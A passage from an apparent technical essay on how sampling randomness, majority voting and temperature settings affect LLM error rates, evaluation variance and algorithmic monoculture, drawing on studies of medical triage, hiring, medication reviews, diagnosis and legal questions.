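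More votes can also increase the total number of errors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases have p(x) = 0.1 and the other 200 have p(x) = 0.55. The expected number of errors is 190 with one answer per case, about 124 with a majority vote of seven and about 169 with a vote of 101, and it approaches 200 as the vote grows further. A vote of seven already removes nearly all the errors on the easy cases, so larger votes mostly add errors on the hard ones, where each answer is more likely to be wrong than right. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in accuracy in real systems and explained it by the mix of easy and hard questions. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, constructs five populations of cases that all have a single-answer accuracy of 75%, yet voting leaves accuracy unchanged in one, lowers it in another and, in two more, makes it change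 direction as votes are added.

A hospital therefore can't tell from the average error rate whether to use voting. It can learn much more by getting two answers per case on cases with known solutions. In *Two Calls, Two Moments*, Liu proves that a vote of three must make fewer errors than a single answer if the proportion of cases with exactly one right answer is more than twice the proportion with two wrong answers. In the first example these proportions are 16.4% and 5.8%, so the vote must help. These two figures alone show that the vote makes between 74 and 126 errors per 1,000 cases, and the actual number is 103.

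GPT-5.2's triage results fall far short of this condition. The model was wrong on all ten runs for 12 of 50 notes, so the proportion with two wrong answers is about 24% or more. The 10 notes whose triage band changed between runs could add at most about 10% with exactly one right answer. A vote might still have helped with those 10 notes but had almost no chance of correcting the 12.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote even if the model usually gets the case wrong. Suppose the right band of urgency has probability 0.4 and the four others have 0.15 each. A single answer is wrong 60% of the time, but a large vote will almost always be right. As *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves, the right answer beats a wrong one in the long run only if the model gives it a higher probability. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower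 bound on the chance that n samples pick the model's most probable answer, right or wrong:

1 − (A − 1) e^(−nγ²/2)

A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the top two. With five bands and a gap of 0.5, 36 samples guarantee a 95% chance that the most probable answer wins the vote. With a gap of 0.05, the bound requires about 3,500. The bound is cautious, so fewer samples will often be enough, but near-ties still take many samples to settle by voting.

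### Always giving the likelier answer

If a system always gave the likelier of the two answers, it would make 50 errors in the first example, compared with 140 from random draws. But those 50 callers would get the same wrong advice every time, so rerunning the system would never reveal the errors. With random sampling, two draws for one of these callers disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which gives a reviewer some chance of noticing.

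Disagreement between two draws is a weak warning of error. Across all 1,000 cases, two draws disagree on 164, but only 16 of these come from the 50 hardest cases. In another 58 cases, both draws are wrong. Those 58 errors would remain even if reviewers checked every disagreement and always found the right answer. The system would make fewer errors with no review if it always gave the likelier answer. An operator could instead give callers the likelier answer and use the two draws only to decide which cases to review. That would leave 34 errors with the same 164 checks.

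Disagreement also can't show which answer is right. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) measures a model's inconsistency on a case as the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). Cases with p(x) = 0.2 and p(x) = 0.8 therefore both score 0.2, although the model is usually right about the first and usually wrong about the second.

Giving the likelier answer every time isn't always better than sampling. In the second example it makes 200 errors, compared with 190 from single draws, because it is always wrong on 200 cases that a single draw would get right nearly half the time. It does better when most of the errors from sampling come from cases that the model usually gets right.

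Greedy decoding only approximates this ideal, as the example with "Go", "Book" and "Arrange" showed. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) note that token-by-token methods generally don't find the most probable complete text. Across eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, they found that settings that produced more probable text did not reliably improve accuracy.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) proves that sampling with a vote can do far better than greedy decoding in an artificial setting, where a model searches step by step for a hidden list of yes-or-no coefficients with few examples to guide it. With ten coefficients, greedy decoding can get stuck in a loop and finds the right list at most about 20% of the time, while sampling with a vote succeeds at least 99.8% of the time, given enough steps. Triage differs greatly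 from this setting, but an operator who wants the model's most probable conclusion still has to estimate it by sampling, and in the first example five samples leave 96 errors instead of 50.

### Ten thousand identical requests

Suppose 10,000 people fill in an online symptom form in exactly the same way, and the probability of wrong advice, p(x), is 0.02. With independent sampling, the number who get wrong advice has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A deterministic system gives wrong advice to none of them or to all 10,000.

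A system that always gave the likelier answer would make no errors here. Greedy decoding would usually do the same. If the operator used the same randomly chosen seed for every request, there would be a 2% chance of 10,000 errors and a 98% chance of none. The expected number would still be 200, but the standard deviation would be 1,400.

When people word their notes differently, a deterministic system's errors may vary too. If r is the correlation between errors in any two people's answers, the variance of the number of errors is

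n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

Even r = 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 443. Variation in wording therefore does much less than fresh random draws to prevent mass errors, unless it makes the errors almost independent.

Determinism brings an error to light sooner, but it doesn't reduce the average number of people harmed by then. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone recognises and reports each wrong answer. On average, 100 people get wrong advice up to and including the first report, whether the system samples or is wrong every time. That takes about 100 requests with the deterministic system and about 5,000 with the sampling system. The sampling system also has about a 13% chance of getting through all 10,000 requests without a report.

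This comparison assumes that reports arrive immediately. If a harm is discovered only after the service has handled another 5,000 requests, the deterministic system will have given wrong advice to 5,000 more people, and the sampling system to about 100. Sampling therefore protects people most where mistakes are discovered slowly, as with a missed cancer.

A deterministic error is easier to confirm once it is reported, because one rerun reproduces it. A rerun of the sampling system gives the right answer 98% of the time, so staff may decide that the patient misremembered. To confirm the error, they would need to rerun the case many times or find the stored answer.

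Popov and Littlewood analyse testing in which testers recognise every failure and programmers fix every fault they find. Under these assumptions, one test of an input is enough to remove a deterministic fault there. With sampling, a single test will usually miss the problem, and after a repair the tester needs 149 correct answers in a row on that input to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. Perfect repair is also a strong assumption for a language model, since a new prompt or further training can change the answers to other cases.

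To compensate the people who got wrong advice, the hospital has to identify them. If it stored only the inputs, it could rerun a deterministic system once and find that all 10,000 people were affected. With a sampling system, it would also need the stored answers or seeds to identify the 200 people affected.

Paying 10,000 people is much harder than paying 200, even with insurance. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. He was describing a failure at an AI supplier that hits many companies. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* quotes him calling this a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

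A repeated error within one hospital poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing on the website of the law firm Slaughter and May, explain that losses from one system fault might count as a single claim with one payment limit, or as many separate claims. If a policy treated the errors as one claim with a $10 million limit, it would pay an average of at most $1,000 per patient for 10,000 patients, or $50,000 per patient for 200.

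### Why not to measure a sampling system at temperature zero

A tester who wants a steady score may be tempted to set the temperature to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a tester draws m cases at random from a wider population and samples K answers to each. The variance of the average score is

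(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / m

Sampling more answers per case shrinks the second term, but only adding more cases can shrink the effect of the first. Setting the temperature to zero removes the second term but can increase the first.

In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with one token each. At a temperature of 1, the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right on questions where that probability exceeds one half and always wrong on the rest, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. Averaging four answers per question would halve it at a temperature of 1, but no number of repeats would reduce it at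 temperature zero.

The average score stays at 1/2 in that example. In another, Miller spreads the probabilities evenly between 1/3 and 1. Moving to temperature zero then raises the variance between questions from 1/27 to 3/16 and the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, but the higher score is for a system that nobody will use.

In the triage example, a hospital that tested the system at temperature zero, and got the likelier answer each time, would measure an error rate of about 5%. If it then used random sampling with real callers, 14% would get wrong advice. The temperature-zero test would also look more precise, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 cases, compared with 1.1 for a test using one random answer per case.

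Both of Miller's examples assume that temperature zero removes all randomness. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results on reasoning tasks still varied between runs at that setting, so a tester may get the distorted average without getting repeatable results. The variance argument also assumes that the tester cares about a wider population of cases. If a hospital only wants to know what a truly deterministic system does with 50 fixed emergency scripts, one run of each gives the exact answer.

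*Entropy Regularization* (2026) argues for using greedy scores to compare models with different training. Training can sharpen a model's probabilities, much as lowering the temperature does, so its sampled score may rise even though it ranks possible answers no better than before. Greedy scores avoid this because sharpening does not change which token is most probable. That is a good reason to use them in research on training, but an overseer should count the gain in the sampled score because the sharper model gives fewer callers a wrong answer. Greedy accuracy was also higher than sampled accuracy on all three of the paper's benchmarks, including 57.1% against 52.4% on a set of programming problems, so the choice of score can change the average.

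Repeated sampling helps most on small tests and in comparisons between models. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) averages 16 answers per question because some of its tests have only 30 questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repeats would have narrowed their median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because most of the variance lay between problems. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that randomness within questions usually matters more when two models answer the same questions, because much of the shared difficulty cancels out. On a programming test with 164 questions, combining this pairing with repeated sampling reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A hospital that wants to know whether an update worsened a model's advice should therefore give both versions the same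 cases several times.

The best number of repeats also depends on what each case costs. Zhou and colleagues derive it as

K = √( E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) × cost of a case / cost of a run )

In the triage example, if a clinician's time makes each new case cost as much as 100 runs, about 15 runs per case is best. If a new case costs no more than a run, one or two runs per case are enough. Using the formula requires estimates of both variances, which a single run per case can't provide. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs per case was enough.

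## Arguments about many institutions relying on one model

Each hospital, bank or employer chooses a model for its own use, but if most of them choose the same one, a person may get the same wrong answer from all of them. Researchers call this reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Most of their work concerns hiring, where applicants normally get a separate judgement from each employer.

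### Two employers and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two employers, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both employers the same ranking. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

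Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any employer. An employer using its own judgement can rank them in six ways, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, because each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5. The employer then ranks all three correctly 38% of the time, and the algorithm does so 41% of the time.

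| What the employers use | Average value of each employer's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 62.1 |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 63.8 with the algorithm, 61.4 without |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 |

Each employer gains by switching to the algorithm, but when both switch, they end up below their starting value of 62.1. The shared ranking puts A last 12.7% of the time, and then neither employer hires A. When the employers judge separately, the second makes its own assessment of the remaining candidates, and A goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

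Kleinberg and Raghavan use the analogy of a committee with two posts to fill. Under their conditions, the committee should rank the candidates again the next day instead of hiring the runner-up from its first ranking. A randomly sampled model could also produce a new ranking each time, but the proof assumes that the rankings' errors are independent given the candidates' true values. Two rankings sampled from one model would share the model's consistent errors about a candidate, so they would bring only part of the benefit.

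The loss in this example is small, and later work suggests that large losses are unusual. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a related result that when employers choose freely between shared and separate rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.

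### When every employer rejects the same person

Hedden and Raghavan trace the best-known objection to monoculture to the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman argue that an employer who rejects a good applicant arbitrarily does not wrong that applicant unless the rejection is wrong for another reason, such as racism or a broken promise, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. The applicant can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same quirk can shut that person out of the whole job market, and a harm that serious needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even the fact that a rule serves employers well may not be enough. Creel and Hellman therefore want to stop the same people from being rejected everywhere, for example by keeping several models of similar accuracy and picking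 one at random for each decision.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the resulting pattern outcome homogenization and measure it as a ratio:

H = share of people whom every institution fails / product of the institutions' failure rates

If three banks each reject 20% of applicants, independent decisions would leave 0.8% of people with three rejections. If 4% actually get three, which is five times as many, H is 5. The researchers trained models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source, although the two groups had almost identical error rates. A regulator who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. Building on a shared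 pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in a test on photographs it made failures less concentrated than training from scratch did.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions by pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on online games for 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, its models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In an older experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. Comparing the two studies probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a supplier, because the invented applicants were meant to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability and weak ones will often be rejected everywhere. Pymetrics also reused each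 person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against many applications.

The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 models to see what would have happened if each had applied everywhere. The models were deterministic, so one run per applicant and model was enough. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited applicants to more realistic sets of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the share of applicants rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

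### The case for a lottery

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a person has a claim to something when fairness is a reason to give it to them. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, choosing between them by a fixed rule overrides one patient's claim, while holding a lottery respects both claims by giving each patient a chance. Broome would also hold a lottery when one claim is stronger, with better odds for the person who has it.

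Suppose the patients' claims depend on their chances of surviving with the kidney, which are 51% and 49%. It seems harsh to give the second patient no chance of getting it. But if the survival chances are 99% and 1%, a lottery that the weaker patient wins seems very unfair. Jain and colleagues adapt this objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. The expected number of deaths can't explain the difference between the two cases. If the lottery odds match the survival chances and whoever misses out dies, both lotteries lead to about one more death per hundred kidneys than always choosing the stronger patient. The second lottery seems worse because it can deny the kidney to a patient with a far stronger claim.

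Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and fills the rest by drawing lots among people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss records, using a model to choose a quarter of job seekers for help. When the model took its top predictions, about 63% of those chosen did stay unemployed for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places lowered this success rate by only 0.8%. In a separate simulation, a partial lottery that lowered expected success by 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%, provided there were more than two decision-makers.

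They also argue that a strict ranking implies more precision than the model has. If an engineer retrains the model on different samples of the same data, some people move above or below the cut-off. One of their lotteries gives a place to everyone selected by every retrained version, and gives everyone else odds that depend on how many versions selected them.

### Objections to randomizing

Hedden and Raghavan point out that monoculture doesn't reduce the number of jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without one however employers choose, though monoculture can change which ten. This answers the claim that shared algorithms leave more people jobless, but not the complaint of someone who misses out because of a quirk in the algorithm. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places, and the number of patients who can get correct medical advice isn't fixed.

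They also doubt Broome's case for weighted lotteries, since fairness might require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim. A related objection is that like cases should be treated alike, so two applicants with the same record should get the same decision. A defender of lotteries can reply that both applicants had the same chance. That is a good answer when only one of two patients can have a kidney, but a much weaker one when an institution could have given both people what they needed.

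People may also dislike having chance decide something important, and feel that whoever turns them down should have a reason. Jain and colleagues note that institutions have used lotteries for places at some public schools and medical schools, and for COVID-19 treatments. Lotteries can work in public life, as these examples show, but people might still not accept a hidden draw inside a language model. A rejected borrower might learn that the same application would have succeeded on a second try. The bank would have no good answer to the borrower's complaint if it had only left the temperature at its default and never decided that a lottery was fair.

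Hedden and Raghavan also argue for a single algorithm on the grounds that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes follow directly from one ranking than when they depend on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. The pymetrics study partly supports this, because data from one supplier covered 1,746 positions. Under a US guideline, regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The company's pooled results passed this test, but Bommasani and colleagues found that about 11% of the positions with enough data failed it for Black applicants. Having a single supplier made this check possible, but it also required the company to share its data and the researchers to examine each position separately.

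A shared system could also combine many estimates. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, employers hired the best people when they averaged their separate estimates into one shared score. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when all relied on a single estimate. Averaging makes mistakes rarer, but all the employers still make the same remaining ones.

### Whether a higher temperature supplies diversity

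When many institutions rely on one model, sampling its answers can keep some people from being rejected everywhere. Suppose a model recommends an applicant 30% of the time. If ten employers all use the model's more likely answer, all ten reject the applicant. If each employer samples its own answer independently, the chance of ten rejections is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. But sampling doesn't remove the model's bias. If the model recommends an equally good older applicant only 25% of the time, that applicant's chance of ten rejections is 5.6%, about twice as high.

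Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a shared bias in randomly sampled answers. They asked ten open-weight models to choose between two job candidates, 20 times per case at a temperature of 1. All ten favoured younger applicants after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about who was better qualified. After post-training, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

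These figures show what would happen if employers used each model's more frequent answer. An applicant whom every model chose 40% of the time would count as excluded, but if each of the ten models were sampled once, at least one would choose that person 99.4% of the time. Sampling could therefore save many of these applicants from being rejected by every model without removing the age bias. Bone and colleagues did not test other temperatures.

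For a one-word decision, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a 5% chance of acceptance into about 19%, and a 95% chance into 81%. This happens to every applicant with those probabilities, whether or not the model has judged them correctly. Higher temperatures don't change which of two applicants has the better odds, although the gap between them disappears as the decision approaches a coin toss. The lotteries that Jain, Creel and Wilson propose are much more selective, because they use chance only in close or uncertain cases.

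Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that people should have several routes to success, including assessments that look at different qualities. Repeated draws from one model can't provide this, because they all rely on the same training. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models produce a narrower range of answers than their source data contains, and that this is hard to correct. Models from different companies should help more, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tend to be correlated too. Rewarding models for being different may not work either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which a game rewarded players for diverging, and human players became more varied but language models stayed as similar as before.

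### Scarce goods and correct answers

The case for lotteries is limited to scarce goods. Jain and colleagues say that randomizing criminal justice would be unfair, because a court must judge each defendant on the facts and not in comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning applies to a drug dose. If a child needs 5 milligrams and a model sometimes recommends 50, the wrong dose doesn't benefit anyone else, because every patient can have the correct one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes randomness that someone controls for a purpose from uncontrolled arbitrariness, and warns that conflicting predictions can be harmful in medical or legal decisions.

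Relying on one model is still dangerous for this kind of advice. If every hospital and pharmacy uses the same model, a parent who seeks a second opinion may get the same answer. Random sampling would sometimes produce a different answer, but it would also give wrong doses to some patients for whom the model's likelier answer is right. A pharmacist with a dosing table is a better safeguard, because the pharmacist's mistakes have different causes from the model's.

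Some services both assess people's needs and allocate scarce goods. In telephone triage, how urgently a caller needs care has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but only one caller can have the last appointment of the day. The service can assess each caller as accurately as possible, then draw lots among those whose needs are too close to rank. If it runs the lottery outside the model, it can publish the odds and store the random seed so that an inspector can check the draw.

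## Experiments that put the same case to a model repeatedly

Researchers have to put the same case to a model many times to measure a case-level error rate. In most tests of AI advice, they ask each question once. A few teams have repeated their questions on realistic tasks in medicine, law, finance and military planning, and their results show how much the advice varies and how a lower temperature affects it.

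### One patient, ten reviews

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) can't carry out as many medication reviews as it aims to, which makes them an obvious task for AI. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a system that uses the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to read a patient's coded health record and look for unsafe prescriptions. An experienced clinician checked its output for 277 patients. The system flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, but its output was fully correct for only 46.9% of the 277.

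The researchers then ran the system ten times per patient and scored each output from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the clinician's findings. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had highly consistent scores, which the team defined as a standard deviation below 0.1. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, since a patient without a problem scores 1 if the system raises no flag and 0 if it raises one. Another language model did the scoring, but its variation was only about a fifth as large as the system's.

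The system was more consistent in deciding whether to flag a patient at all, but only when its first decision was to flag. It repeated a flag on 96.4% of further runs and a decision to clear on only 62.9%. Since the system had already caught every patient with a problem, most of the extra flags were probably false alarms. A clinic that ran each review twice and acted on any flag would therefore give its pharmacists more work and might catch nothing new.

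Normand and colleagues also used the repeated runs to check the human review. The clinician could see the system's output while assessing each patient, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with it about whether there was a problem. From the repeat rates, the researchers calculated that a fresh run would match the clinician's assessments only 87.8% of the time. If seeing the output had made no difference, the run on the screen should have matched those assessments no better than any other run. The gap of 7.9 percentage points suggests that the clinician leaned towards whatever answer appeared. It may understate the effect, because the calculation assumes the first run cleared all 71 patients without a problem, when it had flagged 12 of them. A reviewer who approves one random output might therefore have approved a different one just as readily.

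### When the model places the order

Some medical systems are agents, which act through software instead of only writing advice. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. The tasks included recording an observation, requesting a referral and ordering a medicine. Each model attempted each task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7.

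At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order on at least one run in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28 tasks, the clinical content varied: the test or procedure code in 23, a recorded value in 18, the medicine in five and the dose in three, with some tasks varying in more than one of these ways. At a temperature of 0.05, the model placed orders in 21 tasks. Its orders differed between runs in 11 of those tasks, but never in clinical content.

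MedAgentBench normally scores one attempt per task as a pass or a fail. In 22 of the 43 tasks at the higher temperature, the model failed all five times but placed different orders, so the simulated patient's care varied without changing the score. Some orders also went to an address that the record server would reject, although the simulation returned a success message. Hospital staff who relied on such a message would believe they had made a referral when they hadn't.

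Neither model passed any task every time while also changing what it ordered. The experiment therefore shows weak models failing in different ways, but not whether a good model would vary its orders and still pass. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the team compressed them to fit on one consumer graphics card. A hospital that can't send records outside its own network might use similar models, but their results would be weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

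### Why a stable average can hide unstable advice

Some mutations make a tumour resistant to a particular cancer drug. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) tested whether models recommend the drug in such cases, using expert-curated databases as the answer key. A model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, call the evidence insufficient or advise against it. The first two counted as endorsements. The main tests used a temperature of zero, but the researchers also took three answers per case from four models at a temperature of 1.

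| Model | Drugs endorsed despite resistance, temperature 0 | Three runs at temperature 1 | Cases with the same verdict on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 31.4%, 32.7%, 34.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 52.9%, 52.2%, 51.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4% | 70.2%, 72.1%, 72.1% | 80.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 42.3%, 47.1%, 43.9% | 80.8% |

GPT-4o's endorsement rate moved by only one percentage point between the three runs, but its verdict changed on nearly a quarter of the 312 cases. Both are possible because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model endorses the drug in a given case with probability q, three independent answers fail to agree with probability

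1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q)

For GPT-4o this averages 0.244, so q(1 − q) averages about 0.081. Two runs disagree on a case with probability 2q(1 − q), which averages 16%, or about 51 of the 312 patients. On average, half of these patients go from an endorsement to none and half the other way. The standard deviation of the overall rate is only √(0.081 / 312), or 1.6 percentage points.

Testing more cases makes the average rate steadier, but not the advice for any one patient. With 10,000 similar cases, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rate would shrink to 0.3 points, but two runs would still give different advice for about 16% of the patients. A hospital that monitored only the monthly rate would see almost no change. Ashrafi and Daneshjou warn that a verdict for a patient based on a single sample is subject to this noise.

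Two models can also be similarly accurate but differ greatly in consistency. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict, from students' age, sex and answers to other questionnaires, whether they would score above the cut-off on a standard depression questionnaire. The study ran GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times on each of 2,258 students at a temperature of 0.1. On a single run, GPT-5.4-mini was correct for 77.4% of students and Gemini for 77.5%. But GPT-5.4-mini's answers were inconsistent for 23.6% of students, compared with 1.5% for Gemini.

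The models gave a probability, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a positive result. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's reversals came from students near that threshold. All 47 students whose median probability was within 0.05 of it got inconsistent results, compared with 51 of the 1,497 students who were at least 0.2 away. A change from 0.48 to 0.52 between runs is small, but it may determine whether a student gets a follow-up appointment. A counsellor who saw only "positive" or "negative", and not the probability, would not know that the case was close. The reversals also affected 30.6% of the students who actually scored above the cut-off, the group that the screening was meant to find, compared with 20.8% of the others.

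The percentage of cases a model answers inconsistently depends on how many times each case is run, which makes studies hard to compare. If a model endorses a drug 10% of the time, all the answers in a three-run test will agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, so the test will usually miss the variation. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent for 16.5% of a sample of 400 students after five runs at temperature 0.1, and for 23.6% of the whole group after ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which doesn't rise just because researchers run a case more often.

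### What a lower temperature changes

The strongest evidence for using a low temperature comes from a pilot study of emergency diagnosis. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four cases from a training course for emergency doctors and asked it to name three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. They ran each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, both with and without the physical examination findings, for a total of 10,000 runs.

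When the model was given the examination findings, its leading diagnosis was right on every run at a temperature of 0 and on 89.4% of runs at a temperature of 1. Most of the drop came from one case, an infection of the bile ducts, where accuracy fell from 100% to 70.4%. For carbon monoxide poisoning, the model was right on every run at every temperature. Jarrett and colleagues recommend low temperatures for clinical tools that need to be reliable.

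The results without the examination findings support that advice less strongly. At a temperature of zero, the model put a wrong diagnosis first on all 250 runs in two of the four cases. One was myxedema coma, a life-threatening lack of thyroid hormone, which the model ranked first on 9.2% of runs at a temperature of 1. The other was the bile duct infection, which was not among the model's three diagnoses on any of the 1,250 runs across all temperatures. The missing findings included jaundice and pain in the upper right abdomen, and random sampling did not make up for their absence. Averaged over the four cases, the leading diagnosis was right 50% of the time at a temperature of zero and 48% at 1.

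Low temperature still had an advantage for a doctor who read the whole list. At temperature zero, the model always ranked myxedema coma too low but included it among the three diagnoses on every run, compared with only 82.8% of runs at temperature 1. Whether a repeated error does harm can therefore depend on how much of the answer the reviewer sees.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found much smaller effects on accuracy:

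| Task and model | Temperatures | Correct, lower and higher temperature | Variation between runs, lower and higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with examination findings, GPT-4o | 0 and 1 | 100% and 89.4% | 4.5 and 26.25 different diagnoses per case |
| Diagnosis without examination findings, GPT-4o | 0 and 1 | 50% and 48% | not reported |
| Hospital orders, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.7 | 31% and 30% | 8% and 29% of pairs of runs differ |
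| Hospital orders, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 and 0.7 | 22% and 18% | 33% and 78% of pairs of runs differ |

The differences in accuracy fit the theory of repeated sampling. When GPT-4o had the examination findings, its most likely diagnosis was right in all four cases, so random draws could only add errors. The small models failed most of the hospital tasks at either temperature, so a random draw mostly replaced one wrong order with another. In the cancer study, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed each model's endorsement rate by at most four points, because the cases that improved roughly balanced those that got worse. In the three table rows that include a measure of variation, the higher temperature made the output less consistent.

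Jarrett and colleagues' study should carry limited weight by itself. It used four cases and one version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and its editors chose cases with a single clear diagnosis. Real emergency cases are less clear-cut, and the diagnosis a model is most likely to give will be wrong for some of them. The study shows that a high temperature can make advice wrong when it would otherwise be right, but not how often that happens across a hospital's patients.

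Lowering an already low temperature may do very little to make a model more consistent. Yang and colleagues ran each of two models on the same 400 students, five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.1. GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent for 15.5% of students at zero and 16.5% at 0.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gemini was inconsistent for about 1% at both temperatures. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice between these two temperatures. Some variation remains at zero because of rounding on shared servers, and a tiny change can reverse the result when a case is near a cut-off.

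Models differ just as widely on financial tasks. In tests at a temperature of zero with fixed seeds, the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B gave identical output on all 16 runs, while GPT-OSS-120B, the model from the NHS study, was consistent only 12.5% of the time. With so few runs, the larger model's true figure could plausibly be between 3.5% and 36%. Consistency also depended on the task. Database queries stayed the same even at a temperature of 0.2, but between 25% and 75% of answers based on retrieved company documents changed.

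These results measure repetition, not accuracy, so they don't show that a bank should use a small model for anything an auditor will check. A small model may repeat more mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B's long reasoning also makes exact repetition less likely. If only the wording changes, the bank could accept that and check that the figures and citations stay the same. An auditor who needs to reproduce the report exactly would still have a problem.

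### Questions on which experts disagree

Researchers in the medical studies could compare each answer with a diagnosis, a database or a clinician's judgement, but legal questions often have no comparable reference answer. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) chose 500 hard cases in which at least one judge on a US federal appeals court had dissented. OpenAI's model o1 condensed each case into a statement of the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at a temperature of zero.

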